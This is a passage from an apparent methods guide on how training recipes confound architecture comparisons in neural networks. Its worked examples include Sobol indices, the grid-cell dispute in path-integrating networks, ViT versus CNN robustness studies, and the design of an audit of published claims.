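V₁ is the variance of the average gap across the values of x₁. Sobol indices express the parts as shares of the total:

Main effect of x₁: S₁ = V₁ / Var(D)

Total effect of x₁: T₁ = (V₁ + V₁₂) / Var(D)

In the invented scores that illustrated factorial designs, the transformer's lead over the MLP was −6 under SGD with weak weight decay and −2 with strong, and 22 and 26 under AdamW. The lead averages −4 under SGD and 24 under AdamW, each 14 away from the overall average of 10, so V for the optimizer is 14² = 196. It averages 8 under weak decay and 12 under strong decay, each 2 away from the overall average, so V for weight decay is 2² = 4. The total variance is 200, of which the optimizer accounts for 98% and weight decay for 2%. A paper with these results should report the lead separately for each optimizer but could average over weight decay.

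Decomposing the eight scores themselves gives a different ranking, with weight decay having the largest main effect (35%) and the optimizer the smallest (5%). A setting that strongly affects the scores can have little effect on the comparison, so a researcher who wants to know how far a comparison holds across training recipes should decompose the gap.

The shares also depend on the range of values tested for each setting, so a small share means only that the setting mattered little over that range. For the logarithms of the 15 ratios above, the MLP's λ accounts for 61% of the variance and the transformer's λ for 39%. Dropping the weakest decay for each architecture swaps the two shares.

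### Predicting results for untried recipes

Four settings with ten values each make 10,000 recipes, too many to run. Bell and colleagues instead train a limited number of networks and fit a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the result of any recipe in the range. They use a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. They then choose the next recipes to run by which would most reduce the uncertainty over the whole range.

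Ordinary tuning chooses the runs most likely to score well, which gives a distorted picture of how the settings affect performance. Bell and colleagues showed this by comparing tuning with exploration on two settings of a simple classifier, with 23 further runs for each. Both found about the same best accuracy. Tuning suggested a single good region, whereas exploration revealed a long plateau along which one setting could take any value if the other changed with it.

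They then compared SGD with Adam on an image-classification network, varying the learning rate from 0.0001 to 1 and Adam's constant ε from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴. Both optimizers used the same learning rate in each comparison. SGD was more accurate over a large middle region, while Adam was more accurate below a learning rate of about 0.001 and again near the top of the range, where the predictions were less certain. The learning rate had a main effect of 99% on the accuracy gap, and ε had almost none.

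Cooper and colleagues, in contrast, had found that tuning ε removed SGD's advantage. But the values of ε that worked for them were above 10¹⁰, far outside the range Bell and colleagues studied. So the two results don't conflict, and Bell and colleagues' result doesn't show that ε is unimportant in general. They accept that the range is itself a choice, but argue that choosing a range is more principled than choosing a single point, and that it makes the assumptions explicit, so critics can extend the range.

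In their other large study, Bell and colleagues tested whether large batches reduce accuracy on new data. Accuracy held up in all three convolutional architectures they studied, as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. Learning rate and batch size had main effects of only 3% and 2% but total effects of 19% and 15%, which suggests an interaction. The evidence is weak, since each total effect has an uncertainty of 11 points and the data were only 1.7 times more probable under a model with an interaction than under one without. Bell and colleagues had also discarded 124 of the 224 runs for failing to fit their training data, so the remaining runs were selected by a result of training.

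A surrogate of this kind can miss sudden changes. Manir and Rupa's MLP grokked fastest at λ = 0.001 but could not fit its training data at 0.002. A smooth model with no run near 0.002 would probably predict fast grokking there. It is safer to model whether a run succeeds separately from how long it takes, and to train real networks on both sides of any boundary the surrogate predicts.

### How far a recipe can move before the conclusion changes

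A tipping point is the value of a setting at which the conclusion changes sign. With five seeds, Manir and Rupa's transformer had a mean delay of 50,800 steps at both λ = 1 and λ = 5. The MLP's delay is about 23/λ steps, so the two are equal when the MLP's λ is

23 / 50,800 ≈ 0.00045

The MLP therefore leads from about 0.00045 to somewhere between 0.001 and 0.002, a two- to fourfold range. Two laboratories could easily choose values that differ by more than that. The lower limit is also uncertain, since raising or lowering the transformer's mean delay by one standard error, about 17,300 steps, moves it to 0.00034 or 0.00069.

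A tipping point matters most when it is close to values people commonly use. In Bell and colleagues' comparison of SGD with Adam, one tipping point is a learning rate of about 0.001, a common choice for Adam. Experimenters who use slightly different rates near that value could easily reach opposite conclusions.

Changing one setting at a time can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. Suppose architecture A leads by 12 points, and each doubling of either the learning rate or the batch size reduces the lead by 4. Either setting alone would have to rise eightfold to remove the lead, but if both rise together, each needs to rise only by a factor of 2.8.

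### Grid cells in networks trained to track position

Grid cells are neurons in the brains of mammals that fire when the animal is at any of the points of a triangular lattice across a room. Experiments link them to path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported that recurrent networks trained to path integrate develop units with this firing pattern if their units cannot have negative activity. This suggested that the task itself leads to grid cells.

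In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to test how far that conclusion holds. They varied the architecture (four recurrent designs), activation function, optimizer, dropout, regularization, seed and training target. Each network received its starting position and velocity in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to output its position in some form. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of hexagonal symmetry.

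Most of the networks learned to track position, but few had any grid-like units. The training target mattered most, though strictly it is part of the task rather than the recipe. Networks that had to output coordinates did not develop grid cells. Neither did networks with Gaussian targets, in which each output unit is most active at its own place and less active further away. Grid cells appeared only with a target that subtracts a wider bump from a narrow one, so that each output unit is suppressed in a ring around its place. Even then, whether they appeared could depend on the seed and other settings.

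The frequencies in the target explain why. In one dimension, a narrow bump of height α_E and width σ_E minus a wide one of height α_I and width σ_I contains a wave of frequency *k* with strength

α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²k²/2)

The Fourier transform of a single Gaussian is largest at k = 0, which corresponds to a constant. Subtracting a second Gaussian that is twice as wide and half as high cancels the k = 0 term, and the strongest wave then repeats every 6.5σ_E. According to Sorscher and colleagues' theory, training amplifies this wave, and non-negative activity favours hexagonal combinations of it. The experimenter's choice of σ_E therefore sets the grid spacing, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spacing increased with σ_E.

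The form of the target also mattered. Earlier papers had described two bumps of equal height, but their code used a difference of softmaxes, which corresponds to one particular ratio of heights. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, no grids appeared. In a dense sweep of other height ratios that the theory allows, one run in 1,086 did better than the networks trained on the softmax version. Two runs with the same settings as that one but different seeds did poorly. Targets with varied widths and several bumps per unit, which are closer to real place cells, produced no grid cells, although the networks tracked position just as well.

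Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that these results agree with their theory, because grid cells appear robustly where the theory predicts them and not elsewhere. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered that this agreement supports their own point, since the theory is about the structure of the target, not path integration. They said they had never objected to tuning itself, only to presenting grid cells as a natural result of the task.

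Part of the dispute was about how sensitive grid cells are to the target's width, σ_E. The reply showed that in networks of 4,096 units, grid cells persist when σ_E varies between 11 and 13 cm. The 2022 sweep covered 8 to 20 cm with 1,024 units and found grid cells highly sensitive to the width. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the wider sweep with 4,096 units and found the same sensitivity, so network size does not explain the disagreement. Both findings can be true, because grid cells can persist at widths near 12 cm and disappear at widths further away.

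The training recipe also mattered. Sorscher and colleagues had released code in which Gaussian targets did produce lattices, though square ones, in a more complex LSTM-based network with 50% dropout. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattices disappeared when they reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or replaced Adam with SGD.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, reviewed the dispute and called the need for fine-tuning "clearly not fatal", since the brain could use the right parameters. They were more troubled by the training target, because a plain Gaussian fits real place cells better. Schaeffer et al. (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, had also found two of the theory's assumptions unlikely after checking them against recordings of place cells.

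Dorrell and Whittington still give path integration a role. Models trained on the special target without path integration produce hexagonal units whose lattices fall into two groups, rotated by 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, as in real grid cells. The target and the task therefore explain different features of the result. The review also describes experiments in which standard recurrent networks could path integrate without their grid-like units, because other units, active in parallel bands, performed the computation.

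The measurement can also affect how robust a result looks. In a newer paper, *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what an animal will sense next, using 1,000 combinations of noise, masking and memory decay. According to the abstract, grid and place cells coexist across all these combinations, but according to the results section, grid-like patterns fail to emerge when much of the input is masked.

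For their main network, Wang and colleagues counted units with a grid score above 0.3 and found 58. For the sweep they lowered the threshold to 0.1, where they counted 542 grid-like units, so the sweep doesn't show how many of the 1,000 networks would meet the stricter threshold. They also report that the count fell from 58 to 3 when they removed a constraint that makes each unit either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory. However, across ten seeds of the constrained network, the count averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 19, so 3 is only 1.4 standard deviations below average. Training the unconstrained network with several seeds would show whether this change in architecture really lowers the count.

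### Whether a wide sweep makes every conclusion look fragile

Almost any result disappears under a bad enough training recipe, so critics could discredit a finding just by testing a wider range of recipes. Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, raise this concern about psychology, where the people repeating a study also have choices to make. The concern is justified when researchers report the share of recipes that support a conclusion, because adding poor recipes can make that share arbitrarily low.

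However, adding poor recipes does not move a tipping point. If the MLP leads from λ = 0.00045 to at least 0.001, training it at a hundred other values will only locate the ends of that range more precisely. Researchers should therefore report the region in which a conclusion holds, and give the share of recipes that support it only with the weights assigned to those recipes. They should also set the limits of the sweep in advance. If a recipe turns out to be unreasonable, excluding it for both architectures is better than removing individual runs that went badly. Bell and colleagues suggest registering the whole multiverse before training, which would also stop a researcher from choosing a narrow sweep to make a favoured result look robust.

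How much a sweep can refute depends on the claim. One successful recipe is enough to show that a network *can* develop grid cells, even if many others fail. Widespread failure does count against the claim that grid cells arise generically from path integration, because that claim covers most reasonable recipes. The objection about bad recipes is weak against Schaeffer and colleagues' main result, because most of their networks learned the task and they had concentrated the sweep around settings known to produce grid cells. Their most informative finding is that the emergence of grid cells depends on the target, since the low overall share of networks with grid cells would change if they had sampled the targets differently.

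In Manir and Rupa's comparison, which used SGD for the MLP and AdamW for the transformer, the MLP had a shorter mean delay at λ = 0.0005 and 0.001 than the transformer had at λ = 1 or 5. The estimated lower limit of the MLP's range is λ = 0.00045, and the MLP fails to train at 0.002. With five seeds per setting, the MLP's lead could be due to chance.

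## Judging published comparisons, and how often they are confounded

Most people who read a claim about architectures cannot retrain the networks. They can usually tell from the paper, its appendix and perhaps the code whether a comparison is confounded, but they can rarely tell what the result would have been without the confounder.

### Six questions to ask in order

The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one limits how much good answers to later ones can help. For example, if the transformers and MLPs were trained with different optimizers, running thirty seeds per architecture still won't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the optimizer.

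1. What differed besides the architecture? The reader should list the data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule, weight decay, batch size, initialization, training length and augmentation (random changes to the training examples) for each network. If the paper omits a setting, the reader should treat it as unknown, not as equal.
2. Who chose each setting, and how? Settings come from a search, an earlier paper, a software default or somebody's judgement. A default normally suits the architecture that somebody first tuned it for.
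3. Do the search ranges contain the optima? A best value at the edge of a range is a warning sign, and so are unequal search budgets.
4. What justifies the stopping point? The limit should come from pilot runs of the slower architecture, or the paper should show the whole course of training.
5. How many independent training runs does each architecture have? Attention heads, checkpoints and test examples are not runs.
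6. Did the researchers validate their measure on networks whose mechanism they knew, and did they use the same analysis settings for every architecture?

Results depend on who chose the settings, even when everyone involved is competent. Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, gave 31 people up to two hours each to tune the same image classifier, with the same data, hardware and random seeds. Accuracy rose with experience (rank correlation 0.60), but even the experts' results differed by as much as 5 points. Two equally good architectures could therefore differ by that much if a different expert tuned each one.

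Analysis settings can create differences too. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. The search covered 15,840 combinations of seven analysis choices, with every option taken from a published implementation. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim about the circuit, and 73.2% of the pairs of claims disagreed. The network was the same throughout, so two teams that studied two architectures with their own preferred settings could easily report different mechanisms even if the mechanisms were the same. As a related check, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the average similarity between the mechanisms found with each pair of seeds.

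Readers who guess what the missing runs would have shown may often be wrong. In *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), Ren, Guo and colleagues asked ten machine-learning researchers to predict which of three training set-ups would do best on a synthetic dataset. The researchers were right 51% of the time on average, and the best of them was right 66% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The leading language models scored about 76% overall, but only 58–61% when the set-ups differed in architecture alone, and GPT-6 Astra scored 38% on those questions. Real comparisons are probably harder to predict, because each question in the study had a winner that stayed the same across ten seeds.

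### An August 2026 comparison

*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) studies how well a network's recent weight updates predict its next ones. This predictability is a property of training, not a learned mechanism, but comparisons of it can go wrong in the same ways. The paper's simplest measure is the share of weights whose latest change has the same sign as their net change over the next five epochs (passes through the data). Random signs would give a share of 0.5.

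Wang, Tang and Qi compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. The two networks had 2.78 and 2.86 million parameters and trained on the same small photographs. At epoch 5 the share was a little over 0.7 for the transformer and 0.65 for the ResNet. Around epoch 40 it had fallen to 0.60 and 0.52. They concede that the comparison does not isolate architecture, because each model used its own standard learning rate.

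Their appendix lists a learning rate of 0.1 for the ResNet and 0.025 for the transformer. The batch size, schedule, number of epochs and optimizer were the same. Calling the rates "standard" also needs qualifying, because the transformer's was hand-tuned to half its default, while the ResNet's was carried over from plain SGD. The table of settings gives no search range for either rate, so a reader cannot tell how close each was to its optimum.

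The stopping point is less of a worry, because the transformer led at every epoch they measured. However, they compared the architectures epoch by epoch, whereas they compared optimizers at equal training loss because some optimizers train faster than others. Architectures can differ in speed too, so it would help to see them compared at equal training loss as well.

The main set of experiments has one run per combination. Wang, Tang and Qi repeated these particular runs with two more seeds, but they also doubled the transformer's learning rate. Any change in the transformer's results could therefore come from the new seeds or the higher learning rate.

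The sign measure agrees closely with a separate summary of how directly the weights move (correlation 0.978), but a related measure reverses the ranking. The related measure divides the weights into blocks of 16 and counts the blocks whose next movement stays mostly within the directions of recent updates. On this measure the ResNet scored higher in at least seven of eight matched pairs. When the researchers shuffled which weights shared a block, the transformer scored at least as high in all 24 comparisons. In a ResNet, a block of neighbouring weights roughly coincides with one small convolution filter, whose weights tend to move together, whereas the same rule produces arbitrary blocks in a transformer. The researchers report this and advise naming the grouping rule with every such result.

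The sign measure also responds strongly to the training recipe. In the same transformer under plain SGD, the share settles near 0.55 without weight decay and approaches 0.90 with the strongest decay tested. Weight decay cannot explain the gap between the architectures, because both were trained without it. But that gap is only about 0.08, so a fourfold difference in learning rate could matter.

A fairer comparison may not need new training. The main experiments already trained the ResNet and a smaller vision transformer at the same learning rate under four of the six optimizer configurations, although the transformer had only a fifth as many parameters as the ResNet. Without that comparison, the evidence supports only a claim about these two networks at these two learning rates, not a general claim that transformers' updates are more predictable.

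### Vision transformers against convolutional networks

Researchers have done much more to separate the two causes for another claim, that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies had compared a 25-million-parameter ResNet-50 with an 86-million-parameter transformer, and had trained the two differently. They instead used DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, and trained both networks for 100 epochs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both reached about 77% accuracy.

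| Test | ResNet-50, usual form | ResNet-50, best variant | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under patch attack | 19.7% | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| Accuracy under small perturbations | 26.4% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Accuracy on hard natural photographs | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| Error on corrupted images (lower is better) | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Accuracy on images with misleading texture | 8.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

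The transformer's advantage under patch attacks, in which an attacker pastes textured patches onto an image, came from the training recipe. The transformer, DeiT-S, had been trained with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another. CutMix alone raised the ResNet's accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1%, higher than the transformer's. Adding a second augmentation raised it to 52.4%.

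The transformer's advantage against small perturbations also vanished, but for a different reason. Both networks had trained on attacked images for this test. Bai and colleagues say the ResNet adopted the transformer's training recipe, but replacing its ReLU activation with GELU, a change of architecture, closed the gap. Switching the ResNet to the transformer's optimizer, AdamW, made its training collapse.

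In the reverse swap, the transformer was trained with the ResNet's recipe, and its accuracy under a similar attack fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, close to the ReLU ResNet's 32.3%. The GELU ResNet scored 40.3% with the same recipe. So the transformer led the ReLU ResNet by 8 points when each used its own recipe, but under the ResNet's recipe it about matched the ReLU ResNet and trailed the GELU ResNet by 8 points.

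The advantage on images unlike the training data survived, as the last three rows of the table show. Bai and colleagues tried two schedules, two optimizers and several combinations of augmentations on the ResNet, and it still trailed. They conclude that the recipe is not the key to this gap. The answer seems more mixed, since their best recipe closed 34% of the gap on hard photographs, 57% on corrupted images and 53% on misleading textures. They did not search over learning rate or weight decay, which might have closed more. However, they picked the ResNet's best recipe by its scores on these same tests, which favours the ResNet.

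Bai and colleagues attributed the surviving advantage to self-attention. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, tested that explanation by training every network with DeiT's own 300-epoch recipe. An ordinary ResNet-50 still trailed DeiT-S. Without adding attention, they then changed the ResNet to cut the image into patches at the input, as a transformer does, and to use larger filters and fewer activation and normalization layers. The changed network beat DeiT-S on all four of their tests, for example scoring 18.6% to 16.2% on misleading textures. In one variant, patches of 16 by 16 pixels were enough to win all four tests, though accuracy on ordinary images fell to 77.9%, against 79.8% for DeiT-S.

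The surviving advantage therefore came from architecture, but it did not require attention. Since the shared recipe came from the transformer's developers, it is unlikely to have favoured the convolutional networks. The result does not show that convolutional networks are more robust in general, because the researchers searched for better designs only among convolutional networks. They also left out the set of hard natural photographs, on which DeiT-S had scored almost twice as high as the best-trained ResNet.

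Later work mostly finds that the answer depends on which designs are compared. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that transformers beat ResNet-50 under the same training recipe. But ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, beat Swin, a transformer whose attention covers only local windows. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (2024) finds that ConvNeXt beat two transformers on most measures in tests on medical slides, with ResNet-50 well behind. It warns against treating ResNets as representative of all convolutional networks. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes transformers as generally ahead, but the best convolutional networks as comparable.

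Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to equalizing recipes at all. They argue that training both families alike can handicap one of them, and that DeiT does much worse when researchers cut its training to 100 epochs and drop parts of its recipe. They instead compared released models, each trained with its standard recipe, and found no clear winner. This is close to a best-recipe contrast, except that it relies on years of other people's tuning instead of a search. It is useful for choosing a model, but it cannot show which part of a model's design or training explains its results.

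### What released models can show

Comparing released models takes little compute and lets researchers study sizes that few laboratories could train. But *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that these models are not a representative sample of possible models, because developers build them for their own research or commercial reasons. Few are released in versions trained from more than one random seed.

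Matching training conditions across architectures is the simplest way to reduce confounding. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares ResNets and vision transformers that OpenAI trained on the same dataset, and finds the transformers more robust. Differences in data cannot explain this, but differences in learning rate could. Claims of matched training also need checking. *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* (2023) criticizes unfair comparisons and promises a fair one, but its experimenters trained only four of their 29 convolutional networks and used released weights for the others.

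Networks matched on one quantity can differ widely on another. Pinto and colleagues give the example of two vision transformers with 305 and 307 million parameters, one of which needs four times as much computation per image. Matching on accuracy selects networks by a result of training, and can also give noisy results. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), partly trained networks with equal accuracy showed a robustness gap between two training methods of +2.4, −1.5 and +0.5 points for three seeds. The gap shrank to half a point or less near the end of training.

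Researchers can use regression when they have many models. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), for example, assembles 86 pretrained models to find which architectures, training methods and data predict sensitivity to overall shape. A regression estimates the effect of architecture while holding the recorded recipe settings constant, but it works only where the recipes of the architectures being compared overlap. Here are 60 invented models.

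| | SGD, light augmentation | AdamW, strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 30 models, average score 40 | 5 models, average score 48 |
| Transformers | none | 25 models, average score 52 |

In a plain comparison, the transformers are 10.9 points ahead. When a regression includes both architecture and training recipe, the estimated effects are 4 points for architecture and 8 for the recipe. The 4-point estimate depends on five convolutional networks, the only ones that share a recipe with any transformer. Without them, architecture and recipe would be aliased, and no regression could separate their effects. The regression also assumes that the gap would be 4 points under SGD, although the collection contains no transformer trained with SGD.

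Some recipe settings will be unrecorded, and then the best a reader can do is ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose a hidden setting is *s* times as common among transformers as among convolutional networks, and multiplies the chance of a mechanism by at most *r*. According to a bound from epidemiology, it can make the mechanism look more common in transformers by a factor of at most

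rs / (r + s − 1)

If 60% of transformers and 20% of convolutional networks have the mechanism, the observed ratio is 3. A hidden setting with equal *r* and *s* could produce this ratio only if both were at least 5.4.

In medicine, a hidden cause that strong would often be implausible. It is more plausible for neural networks, because a training setting can be universal in one architecture and absent in another. If every transformer in a collection used AdamW and no convolutional network did, *s* would be infinite and the bound would reduce to *r*. A setting that tripled the chance of the mechanism would then be enough to explain a threefold difference between the architectures. In the patch attack comparison, for example, DeiT-S was 2.42 times as accurate as the ResNet, but only DeiT-S was trained with CutMix. Adding CutMix alone multiplied the ResNet's accuracy by 2.49.

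### How often comparisons are confounded

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often claims about learned mechanisms confound architecture with the training recipe. The closest work is Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, which examines whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the first ten papers had a section stating these assumptions. Five treated a validation score, such as the effect of an ablation, as causal evidence without stating the assumptions this requires, and three partly did so.

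Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers using the titles, abstracts and publication details, and again found no dedicated section. They chose the papers deliberately, not at random, and say that the counts cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. They also did not code differences in training recipe.

There are more figures for claims about performance. For *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked researchers with papers at the two conferences how they ran their experiments. The response rates were 35.6% for NeurIPS and 48.6% for ICLR. Of those who replied, 80% at NeurIPS and 88% at ICLR said they had tuned their settings. According to Varoquaux's summary, almost half of those did it by hand, searches typically used fewer than 50 training runs, and the methods used for comparison were also tuned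 in most papers. These figures describe how thoroughly researchers searched, not how many comparisons were confounded, and researchers who had tuned carefully may have been more willing to reply.

Re-evaluations come closer to showing how often published comparisons are confounded. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and comparatively simple methods often beat six of those seven. That is 86%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 97%. If the eleven methods they could not reproduce are included, the share could be anywhere from 33% to 94%.

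*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) found that well-tuned LSTMs outperformed newer architectures. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) found that simpler graph networks could beat more sophisticated ones when all were tuned equally. Both papers show that confounding was a real problem, but neither drew a random sample of published claims, so they don't establish how often it occurred.

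None of these rates can be assumed to hold for comparisons of mechanisms. Confounding could be rarer there, because researchers who compare mechanisms often have no favourite, whereas those who propose a new method gain from a weak baseline. But it could also be more common, because researchers who study mechanisms often use existing networks as they are and tune them less.

Counting known reversals does not help either, because people retest results they already doubt and are more likely to publish a reversal than a confirmation. Suppose laboratories retest 100 comparisons and 20 reverse. If the laboratories publish 18 of the 20 reversals and 16 of the 80 confirmations, 53% of the published retests are reversals, although only 20% of all the retests were.

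An audit to estimate how often published comparisons are confounded would begin with a sampling frame, such as every paper at three named conferences over two years that claims two architectures learn different mechanisms. The auditors would draw 60 of these papers at random and classify one claim from each, because claims in the same paper usually share a training recipe.

They would also fix the coding rules in advance. A claim might count as confounded if a setting on a fixed list always changes with the architecture and nothing in the paper separates the two effects. Tuning each architecture separately would not make a claim about a best-recipe contrast confounded. The rules also need a code for "not reported". *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), an audit of five interpretability papers, notes that a methods section can establish what a paper states but not what its authors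 did.

Two raters should code every claim independently from the full text, appendix and code. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The rules need a trial run, as Lin and Liu's experience shows. Their coders agreed on 57% of papers when judging whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. About 42% agreement would be expected by chance, so κ was only 0.26. Much of the disagreement was over whether an informal remark about limitations counted as disclosure.

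If the raters found 24 confounded claims among the 60, the estimate would be 40%, with a 95% interval of about 29% to 53%. Halving that interval would take about 240 papers. If 10 of the other 36 claims were "not reported", the true share within the sample could be anywhere from 40% to 57%, before allowing for sampling error.

A confounded comparison can still reach the right conclusion, as early studies of vision transformers did about performance on images unlike the training data. To estimate how often removing the confound changes the conclusion, the auditors would have to choose some of the 24 confounded claims at random and train the missing combinations of architecture and recipe. If 3 of 12 sampled claims reversed, the estimated reversal rate among confounded claims would be 25%, with an interval from 9% to 53%.
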